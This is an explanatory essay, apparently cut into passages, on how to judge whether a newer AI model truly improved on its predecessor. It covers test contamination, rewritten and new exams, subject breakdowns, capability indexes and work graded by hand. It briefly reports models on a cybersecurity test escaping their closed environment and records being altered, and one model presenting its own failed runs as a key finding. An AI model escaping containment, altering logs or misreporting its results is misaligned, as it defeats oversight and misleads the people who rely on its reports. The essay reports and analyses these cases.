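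Some tests are hard to rewrite. MMMU-Pro consists of questions with images from university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Anthropic found a large fraction of its images in Mythos Preview's training data and could produce equally difficult variants for only a few questions, so it left the benchmark out of the card. Omitting the score is better than printing one that nobody can interpret, but readers then can't tell whether the model improved on that test.

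### A worked case

Suppose a company's table shows a gain of 10 points, and an independent tester then runs both models on a rewritten version of the test:

| | Original items | Rewritten items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Successor | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| Gain | 10 points | 3 points | |

A reader should first check whether the rewritten questions are as hard as the originals. If they are, then probably 7 of the 10 points came from familiarity with the published questions and the real improvement is about 3 points.

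If the rewritten questions are harder by the same amount for both models, the comparison is still valid. If the added difficulty lowered both scores by 2 points, it would explain the predecessor's whole drop but only 2 points of the successor's 9-point drop, and the gain on the rewritten questions would still be 3 points.

The results can't be explained by careless rewriting that made a random 10% of the questions unanswerable. That would lower the successor's score from 90% to 0.9 × 90% = 81%, which matches the table without any contamination. But it would also lower the predecessor's score from 80% to 72%, and the predecessor scored 78%.

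If rewriting makes the hardest questions harder, the successor's score could fall more than the predecessor's even when neither model has seen the questions before. Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which both models solve 80 and only the successor solves another 10. The rewriter adds an extra step to those 10, and the successor now fails 7 of them. The predecessor loses nothing there because it was already failing all 10. If each model also loses 2 of the easier questions, the predecessor falls from 80% to 78% and the successor from 90% to 81%, the same figures as in the table.

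The successor's wrong answers can help separate the two explanations. If it often gives the old answer to questions whose answers have changed, it is recalling the originals. If it fails at the added step, the rewritten question is harder. Experts can also check difficulty by solving both versions. A model that finished training before the benchmark came out can help too, but it will probably be too weak to show whether the hardest questions changed in difficulty.

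Chance can also produce a difference between the two gains. On a test of about 200 questions, each gain might have a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the gains has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The 7-point difference is then about two standard errors, which is barely enough to distinguish it from chance.

Rewriting questions can change their difficulty more for some models than for others. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase about 100 MMLU questions and tested six models on both versions. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each scored nearly 14 points lower on the paraphrases, which might suggest memorisation. But GPT-4o scored 9 points higher. Its own wording may be easier for it, so the model that rewrites a test shouldn't also be one of the two being compared.

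The 3-point gain on the rewritten questions may still overstate or understate the new model's improvement. It could be too high if the model memorised the method for a question, since the method may still help after the numbers change. It could be too low if the model gives the old answer to a rewritten question that it could have solved had the question not resembled the original.

### Exams held after the training cutoff

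New exams rule out memorised questions without the difficulties of rewriting, as long as both models take the same one.

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a six-problem exam that requires written proofs, took place on 21 and 22 March 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the new model scored 96.7% and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored 69.3% under similar settings. Anthropic had collected "almost all" of Opus 4.8's training data before the exam and was confident that there was no contamination.

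This is strong evidence that the improvement didn't come from memorised answers. The size of the improvement is less certain, because 27.4 points on six problems is about 1.6 problems, and the gain might have been different on another six. Ten attempts at each problem reduce the noise in the answers, but the sample is still six problems. Two of the three AI graders were Anthropic's own models, although each proof received the lowest of the three scores. The USAMO is a mathematics exam, so the results aren't direct evidence about biology or chemistry.

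A new exam can include problems that resemble earlier ones. Anand notes that the evaluation project MathArena found that problems similar to several on AIME 2025 were online before the competition. A model can also benefit from training on thousands of problems of the same kind.

A new exam is also soon old enough that the next model could have seen it in training. Opus 5's cutoff of May 2026 falls after the USAMO, so Anthropic tested it on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad instead. If a company reports a different exam for each generation, readers can compare the two models only if it also runs the predecessor on the newer exam. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also used ArXivMath, a collection of problems from recent research papers, and chose the March and April 2026 problems to avoid contamination. It reported a score of 71.8% but none for Opus 4.7, so readers can't use this test to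 measure the gain.

Few science exams publish new questions every year. One alternative is to use questions that nobody has answered yet. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) mentions a benchmark of unsolved scientific questions, for which no correct solutions exist to train on. Answers to these questions are difficult to grade.

Private test sets, which some current indices use, offer similar protection against copied questions, and that protection doesn't expire with time. However, outsiders can't check the questions or repeat the test. The questions also stop being private once somebody sends them to a company's servers to test its model, and the test's makers then have to trust the company not to train on them.

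### Answers found during the test

When a model can search the web, contamination can happen after training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web before answering, on six medical tests. In one case, the agent was working through a question when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the answer. It then dropped its own reasoning and copied the answer.

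The risk differs greatly between tests. The agent came across explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, but to only three of 149 questions from HLE. Those three answers suggest that contamination raised the HLE score by about 2 points at most. Wang and colleagues estimate that it inflated HLE scores by up to 4%. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches returned no links to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions. But the score on those 77 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, and a link to such a site doesn't necessarily lead to an answer.

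The usual safeguard is a blocklist of sites that the model may not open. For HLE with tools, Anthropic blocks pages known to discuss the exam. It also has Claude Opus 4.6 read the record of each run and counts an answer as wrong if the model took it from such a page. This review matters because no blocklist is complete. Wang and colleagues note that matching web addresses misses answers on forums and teaching sites, and also flags pages that contain no answer.

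A better blocklist can make a new model look worse than it is compared with its predecessor, which took an easier test. When Anthropic improved the blocklist for Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it avoided this problem by rerunning the older models under the new conditions. Their scores therefore differ from those in earlier system cards.

Blocking pages doesn't stop a model from giving answers it memorised in training. BrowseComp answers had leaked onto the web before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, so Anthropic also ran the model without search tools or thinking time, and it scored 24.0%. In some long replies, the model had worked out the answer from general knowledge. Counting only short replies lowered the score to 15.1%, which Anthropic considered a better upper limit on memorisation.

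Knowing 15.1% of the answers in advance would inflate the headline score by much less than 15.1 points, because the model would have found most of those answers by searching anyway. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with tools. If it did know 15.1% of the answers, and those questions were no harder than the rest, it would have scored about 84.6% without that knowledge. The inflation would then be about 2 points, which is small compared with 86.9% but is most of the 3.2-point gain over Opus 4.6, unless the older model had memorised answers as well.

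*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests how well models search when they can't rely on prior knowledge. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed, although people needed about the same effort for both tests. Much of the models' apparent search skill on BrowseComp was the ability to guess an answer and then confirm it. A model with broad enough knowledge can make such guesses even if it never saw leaked questions.

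Cutting off web access may not be enough for the most capable models. In July 2026, according to Angulo and colleagues, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and into other companies' systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. This is a single case, and OpenAI had relaxed the safety settings for the test, but it shows that testers have to monitor the barrier itself. They can't rely on the models' own records alone, because some of those records had been altered in this case.

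### How much of a gain survives

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that contamination "can rarely be ruled out" and that benchmark scores are therefore weaker evidence of ability. They cite a review of 55 studies, which found no detection method that works reliably for every kind of contamination and every kind of model. They also point out that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after its audit found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

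A negative result from any one detection method proves little. Even if developers can't rule out contamination, they can estimate its effect, which may be too small to explain a gain. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview on three versions of SWE-bench. A Claude model compared every solution with the official one and estimated the probability that it was memorised. Anthropic then removed each problem that any of the models appeared to have memorised, which was 8% to 15% of each test at its main setting. Mythos Preview's leads over Opus 4.6 had ranged from 9.5 to 24.4 points and shrank by at most 3.5 points, so most of each lead remained.

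The filter isn't perfect, and Anthropic built both the filter and the model. Its chart suggests that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder problems, because the model's score held steady when they were included while the older models' scores fell. Still, this analysis and the USAMO result have different weaknesses, and the new model kept a clear lead in both.

The larger the gain, the more of the test the new model must have seen for contamination alone to explain it. Suppose a predecessor scores 80% without having seen any of the questions, and a successor of equal ability correctly answers every question it has seen. If the seen questions are a random sample, the successor must have seen half of the test to gain 10 points, but only 5% to gain 1 point. Near the top of GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reported a 1.4-point gain for GPT-6 Astra. That is about three questions, so the model could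 have gained that much by memorising the answers to three questions it would otherwise have missed.

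## Finding where the gain lies

A successor can pass every check so far and still have improved at only one kind of question. It may even have become worse at biology while its total rose. A total score is an average over all the items, so each subject contributes in proportion to its size:

gain in the total = sum over subjects of (share of items × gain in that subject)

Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), so a new model that improved by 10 points in mathematics and not at all in other subjects would gain 4.1 points overall. That is more than Claude Fable 5.1 gained over Fable 5 without tools.

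### Subjects and single items

GPQA Diamond has 93 chemistry questions, 86 physics questions and only 19 biology questions. A model that got every biology question wrong could still score 90.4%. These invented results show how a rising total can hide a loss:

| Subject | Items | Predecessor correct | Successor correct | Change in subject score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 93 | 80 | 86 | +6.5 points |
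| Physics | 86 | 79 | 82 | +3.5 points |
| Biology | 19 | 17 | 13 | −21.1 points |
| Total | 198 | 176 | 181 | +2.5 points |

If each subject counted equally, the successor's average would fall from 89.1% to 85.4% instead of rising. Biology makes up about 10% of the usual total because about 10% of Diamond's questions are on biology, and a biologist has no reason to adopt that weight.

The fall in biology is weak evidence too, because it comes from four questions. If two models were equally good and four items changed, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The successor would have to lose six biology questions and gain none, a fall of 32 points, before an exact test on single runs gave a p-value below 0.05. If the predecessor already answers 14 of the 19 correctly, even a perfect score from the successor would not be a statistically significant gain. The best models now miss about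 seven questions in the whole set, so a further rise on GPQA Diamond provides almost no information about biology.

With item-level results, a reader can list the questions that only the successor answered correctly and those that only the predecessor did. Sorting both lists by what the questions require, such as recalling a fact or reading a figure, may show that most of the gain came from one skill. It is best to choose the groups before looking at the lists, because anyone who sorts fourteen changed questions in enough ways will find an apparent pattern by chance.

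### Uneven scores among the leading models

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis published separate scores for the reasoning and knowledge halves of HLE-Diamond:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

The two models are level on reasoning, so all of Opus 5.5's four-point lead comes from the knowledge questions. The breakdown also makes the difference easier to tell from chance. If we treat the results as separate scores from single runs, the totals are 1.9 standard errors apart, just short of the usual threshold, while the knowledge scores are 2.5 standard errors apart. The knowledge gap may not matter much to someone whose model can look facts up.

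No model led all nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Opus 5.5 led three: HLE-Diamond, FrontierCode 2.0 (coding), and AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge). GPT-6 Astra led both science tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model than Opus 5.5, led one of the three tests of office work.

Opus 5.5 had the highest index total at 58, one point above Astra, but it scored lower on both science tests. It scored 59% to Astra's 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and 61% to Astra's 72% on the hard subset of CritPt, the physics test. These gaps amount to about three tasks out of 70 and four problems out of 40, so they could be due to chance. Still, the science tests don't support the conclusion that the model with the highest total is the best one for science.

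### More right answers and more false ones

When a model can't produce the correct answer, it can respond "I don't know" or make up an answer. An ordinary accuracy score counts both as failures, although a made-up answer does more harm.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it tested the model on the public part of AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics. The model has to answer from memory, and graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, and its rate of hallucinations (false answers) was 6% higher.

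Anthropic didn't specify whether these figures are percentage points. If they are, and both are shares of all the questions, then Opus 5 attempted 17 percentage points more of the test than its predecessor, and about two thirds of the extra answers were right.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. Anthropic's net score subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, so it rose by 11 − 6 = 5 points. If a false answer does a user twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the change is 11 − 2 × 6 = −1, and the older model was slightly better for that user. The Artificial Analysis index instead gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding false answers.

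Other tests of the same model had mixed results on caution. In one, the model had to run an unfamiliar command for which a colleague had supplied a faulty example. The careful approach was to read the documentation first, and Opus 5 did this better than any earlier Claude model, with a nearly perfect score. But Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A reader who saw only one of these results could describe Opus 5 as more or less careful than its predecessor, depending on which one they saw.

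### Right once and right every time

Two models with similar pass@1 scores can differ greatly in how often a user can rely on them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout. Researchers at Google kept an original only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also gave each original to four people and kept the family only if at least three solved it. A quality check then removed another 115 families.

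Each model tried every question six times. If it was right c times out of six, the estimated chance that four attempts would all succeed is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four attempts out of c. Six correct attempts give 1, five give 5/15 or one third, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. The family score multiplies the results for the four questions, so it estimates the chance of getting all sixteen attempts right. A single mistake in 24 attempts cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

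The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. Gaps between models were also wider on the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the family score.

The gap inevitably widens somewhat when a score requires sixteen successes, but how much depends on how the errors are spread. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, its 97.8% success rate would imply a family score of 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. It actually scored 92.4%, because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost never missed the others. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

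The results include several pairs of successive models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.7 points higher than Fable 5.1 on single attempts and 24.0 points higher on the family score. The last column applies the formula from the start of this section to the family scores:

| Kind of task | Families | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points | Contribution to the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 40 | 70.8% | 83.3% | 12.5 | 3.7 |
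| Reasoning and language | 18 | 81.5% | 83.3% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Space and position | 27 | 33.4% | 74.3% | 40.9 | 8.1 |
| Vision | 51 | 30.5% | 62.4% | 31.9 | 12.0 |
| All | 136 | 49.7% | 73.7% | 24.0 | 24.0 |

About five sixths of the gain came from tasks about vision and space. The change in reasoning and language is far too small to distinguish from chance with 18 families. A little of the total gain came from fewer refusals rather than greater skill, since Fable 5.1 refused 1.9% of attempts at these harmless questions and Fable 5.2 refused 0.6%. If refusals and other failures to answer counted as correct, the gain would be 22.2 points.

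GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra only at the higher of the two effort settings tested. At xhigh, the family score rose from 83.4% to 92.4%. At low, it fell from 80.9% to 74.3%. The fall could be chance, because the two uncertainty ranges overlap, but the newer model also used far fewer thinking tokens, averaging 14 compared with its predecessor's 65. Both models solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four attempts at low effort, so the newer one seems to have kept the ability but become less consistent. Someone who runs the model at low effort could therefore get worse results after upgrading, even though the headline score rose.

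Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, although it was one of the models being tested. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of visual errors at 72%.

Extra thinking barely helped Gemini 4 Carbon with vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the model's effort from high to low, its score on the vision family fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%, while its score on the mathematics and algorithms family fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A company could therefore raise a model's average score by letting it think for longer, while barely improving its vision score.

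The exam is a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because its makers chose questions that earlier models had gotten wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. People answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on single attempts. If their mistakes were independent, a person would get sixteen in a row right only about one time in five. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts. The exam also has only seven families about charts and graphs, too few to show much about how reliably a model reads scientific figures.

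### One number for general ability

Breaking scores down shows where a model improved, but launch tables often make it difficult to tell how much it improved overall. The two models may not have been run on the same benchmarks, or both may score close to 100% on the ones they share. To avoid both problems, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

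score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small improvement lets a model solve many more of them.

A program estimates C, D and α from benchmark scores. For the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The program starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1. It predicts the scores, then adjusts C, D and α to make the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores as small as possible. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The program can place two models with no benchmark in common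 on one scale if other models have scores on benchmarks from each.

The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore has to choose two fixed points, and on the published index it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

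Suppose a successor's ability is 155 and its predecessor's is 150. With a slope of 0.1, the same five-point improvement looks very different on four benchmarks:

| Difficulty D | Predecessor (C = 150) | Successor (C = 155) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 95% | 97% | about 2 points |
| 140 | 73% | 82% | about 9 points |
| 160 | 27% | 38% | about 11 points |
| 180 | 5% | 8% | about 3 points |

For D = 140, the scores are σ(0.1 × 10) = 0.731 and σ(0.1 × 15) = 0.818. At any score S, one extra point of ability adds roughly α × S × (1 − S) to the score, which is 2.5 percentage points when S is 50% and about half a percentage point when S is 95%. The same gain in ability therefore raises the score less when the score is near 0% or 100%.

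Converting a small gain near the ceiling back into index points is not a reliable way to show a big advance, because the result depends far more on the assumed ceiling than on the models. With a slope of 0.1 and a ceiling of 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.6% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% are about 3 index points apart, whereas 50.0% and 51.4% would be only 0.6 apart. But if faulty questions put the real ceiling at 96.5%, the same 1.4-point gain corresponds to more than 13 index points. Epoch AI avoids this problem in its indexes for particular fields by requiring at least two benchmarks on which a model scores between 5% and 95%.

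The formula also gives a baseline for judging where a model improved. On the benchmark with D = 140, a rise in ability from 150 to 155 should add about 9 points. If the successor gained only 4, it improved less on that test than on the others. If it gained 15, the company may have trained it specifically for that kind of question, or some of the questions may have leaked.

### How far to trust a single number

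Ho and colleagues concede that no single number fully captures a model's abilities. Epoch AI argues for using one anyway because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Pairs of benchmarks from different fields agreed nearly as well as pairs from the same field.

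The index also predicts a result from outside its data. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85% of the variation in these estimates (on a logarithmic scale). GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

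Both results are more impressive for models years apart than for a model and its immediate successor. A 2025 model would outscore a 2019 model on nearly any benchmark, and Epoch AI points out that including such distant models raises the correlations. Similarly, height and reading ability correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, but a teacher can't use height to judge which of two ten-year-olds reads better.

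The index misses real differences among models of similar age. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their index values predicted, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If a company improved only its model's vision, the model's index value would rise a little, but readers couldn't tell from that value alone that the gain came from vision.

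Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. The first combination gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models high on it were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which is where the "Claudiness" in the title comes from.

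That half may overstate how much the benchmarks have in common. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with values from similar models, which could make the data look more uniform than they are. Other researchers also disagree on the number of separate abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study from 2023 that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found a single general factor.

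A strong common factor could reflect one underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or many unrelated abilities that rise together because companies work on all of them at once. If there is one underlying ability, a higher index value is a reason to expect gains on tasks that nobody has tested. If there are many, a model may not have improved at an unusual task in, say, marine biology unless its developer trained it for something similar. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence that there are many.

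The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. The index doesn't use results on single questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even if every model's answers stayed the same. Epoch AI also keeps adding benchmarks. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it added seven in a single batch around July. Because the program fits all the scores together, a model's value can shift even when its own scores haven't changed, so a reader should take both models' values from the same edition.

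People set the weights in the Artificial Analysis index. If science counted for about 35% instead of 25% and the other categories shrank in proportion, GPT-6 Astra would tie with Claude Opus 5.5, assuming Astra's best CritPt score is used. Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate index for engineers, which gives 30% to engineering knowledge and 20% to science. Epoch AI has field-specific indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity but not for science, so a reader interested in science has only its general index.

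Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that these distances come from the choice of curve. On a curve with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of ability, and going from 50% to 88% takes two. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give other distances.

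Lewis also argues that benchmarks can distort the trend, because their makers design them to separate the models of the day. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, small improvements could still produce large jumps in score. Epoch AI's method can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. The objection affects the order of the models less than the distances between them. A reader can reasonably use the index to judge which of two models is ahead, but a claim that one advance was twice as big as the last relies on the assumed curve.

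Even the order is uncertain when two models are close. On its index, Epoch AI put GPT-5.1 at 150.3 (range 148.8 to 152.0) and its successor, GPT-5.2, at 152.0 (range 149.0 to 157.0). OpenAI released them four weeks apart. According to Epoch AI, the best index value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so four weeks of typical progress is about one point, less than the uncertainty in either value.

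## Judging whether the gain carries over to scientific work

A research group choosing between two models wants to know how each would do at the group's own work, but usually has only exam scores to go on. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict a separately measured result that people care about. Universities check this for an admissions exam by comparing students' scores with their later grades. Readers of a launch table similarly need to know whether a successor that gained several points on GPQA Diamond or HLE will also do better at research tasks.

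### How to measure the link

A tester would run several pairs of predecessor and successor models on both the exam and a set of research tasks, then see whether the pairs with larger exam gains also had larger research gains. The comparison should use gains rather than scores, because scores from models released years apart correlate on almost any two tests.

Suppose five pairs gained 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points on the exam, and 1, 5, 2, 9 and 8 points on the research tasks. Although the correlation is 0.8, a forecast for a sixth pair is still very uncertain. If that pair gains 6 points on the exam, the best-fitting line forecasts a research gain of 5 points, with a 95% prediction interval from about −3 to +13. The new model might even be worse at research, so a useful forecast needs many more pairs.

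Noise in the two gains also hides part of any real link:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of exam gains × reliability of research gains)

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences between the pairs. Near the top of GPQA Diamond, true gains might have a standard deviation of 1 point, while each measured gain has a standard error of 1.5. The reliability is then 1 / (1 + 1.5²), or 0.31. If the research gains have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.31. A weak correlation on a saturated exam therefore doesn't prove that gains on the exam are unrelated to gains in research.

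A relationship between benchmark scores and scientific work that held for past models can also fail for a new one. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that companies sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark, as schools teach to the SAT. Gains on that benchmark then no longer predict the same improvement in scientific work.

### From olympiad questions to research questions

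*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built in two parts, one closer to research than the other. The olympiad part has 100 short-answer questions written by former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads. In one biology question, two drugs change the size of the RNA that cells make from a gene, and the model has to name the process that controls how the cells splice that RNA. The answer is the speed at which an enzyme copies the gene.

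The research part has 60 questions, split equally between physics, chemistry and biology. Doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors wrote them, and each is meant to be a piece of a real project that takes at least three to five hours. Every question has a ten-point marking scheme that also gives points for intermediate steps. For example, on a question about changing particular nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule, an answer earns a full point for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives chemists little control over those positions, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits in general terms. GPT-5 marks the answers, and seven or more points count as a success.

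GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research questions. The 52-point difference doesn't measure how much worse a model is at research than at exams, because the research questions are harder and partial progress below the pass mark doesn't count. A model that improved from four points to six on every question would still have a success rate of zero.

Comparing successive models is more informative. OpenAI's published GPQA Diamond score rose from 85.7% for GPT-5 to 92% for GPT-5.2, but both models scored 25% on the research questions. GPT-5.1, which came between them, scored lower. GPT-5.2 was also run at a higher effort setting than GPT-5. Its research score ranged from 18% to 25% depending on effort, so it might have scored below GPT-5 at matched settings.

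One comparison used only 60 questions, so it could easily have missed a real improvement of a few points. Wang and colleagues averaged 30 attempts, but that doesn't remove the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. OpenAI had also discarded or rewritten questions that its internal models handled well. If those models were closer to GPT-5.2 than to GPT-5, this filtering lowered the newer model's score. The benchmark has no human baseline, and it doesn't require a model to propose a hypothesis, look at an image or do anything in a laboratory.

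### Whole workflows

Terminal-Bench-Science is meant to resemble daily research more closely than existing science benchmarks do. Terminal-Bench argues that those benchmarks test "textbook knowledge or abstract capabilities like hypothesis generation" and not the computational work that scientists do from start to finish. Researchers at Stanford University lead the project. A model passes one of the 70 tasks only if its work passes all of that task's tests.

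Artificial Analysis measured 63% for GPT-6 Astra, 59% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page lists higher scores, 68.1% for Astra and 63.3% for Opus 5.5, but a similar gap between the two. Both testers used the same 70 tasks, which may happen to suit Astra, so their agreement is weaker support for its lead than it seems.

A reader who chose between Opus 5.5 and Astra by their scores on the HLE-Diamond exam would have picked Opus 5.5, which did slightly worse on the workflows, although neither gap is clearly larger than chance. The exam is a better guide when models are far apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the open-weight models, scored 37% on HLE-Diamond and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, far behind the leaders on both.

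A small exam gain can also come with a large gain on workflows. Fable 5.1 scored 3.1 points higher than Fable 5 on HLE without tools, while its Terminal-Bench-Science score in OpenAI's launch table was 52.6%, up from 21.4% for Fable 5. Looser safeguards may account for part of the Terminal-Bench-Science gain, and Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.1 at 40%, which means about nine fewer tasks solved. Even with Snorkel AI's figure, the gain would be 18.6 points, six times the gain on HLE.

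All-or-nothing grading helps explain how this can happen. Suppose a workflow has ten steps, and the predecessor gets each one right 90% of the time. If mistakes are independent, it completes the whole workflow about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A successor that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time, so a gain of 5 points per step becomes a gain of about 25 points per workflow. All-or-nothing grading can also hide a gain. If one step needs a skill neither model has, such as reading a blurred microscope image, both score zero however much the successor improved at the other nine.

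### Real work, graded by hand

Automatic tests can't show whether an employer would accept the finished work. Epoch AI tried to find out using its own staff's tasks. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

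Graders used the standard they apply to employees, and a score is the share of that standard's requirements the work met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because somebody has to find and fix every fault, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. This kind of mistake is serious for a scientist, and an exam question with a fixed answer would never reveal it.

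In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next generation. The two models roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, but when their work was graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

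Across the two rounds, it appears that Fable rose from 65% to about 82% in one generation, while Astra stayed at 65%. That comparison holds only if the tasks and standards stayed the same, and Epoch AI changes them. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first tries.

With only eleven tasks, part of the gap could also be due to chance. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over eleven tasks has a standard error of 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. An average gap of 17 points would then be about 2.3 standard errors from zero. A single task on which one model scored 100% and the other zero would contribute about 9 of the 17 points.

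Epoch AI's tasks are desk work about AI, judged by one employer's standards, including its preferences in charts. Another test of professional work put the same models in a different order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including biology and materials science, but rated it poorly at software engineering. Even when tests resemble real work, which model is better depends on whose work is tested. A biologist would learn more from the GDPx results for biology alone than from either average.

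### A safety judgement that went against the scores

Anthropic faced the same problem in July 2026, when it had to decide how dangerous Claude Opus 5 might be in biology. Under its safety policy, it had to judge whether the model could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with the existing Claude Mythos 5.

On short automated tests, Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. In one test, each model received a set of RNA sequences with measured scores and had about two hours to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same problem to 57 people from the field. It had never published the sequences, so neither model could have seen the answers. Each model made eight attempts, and Opus 5 had the higher median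 result on both prediction and design.

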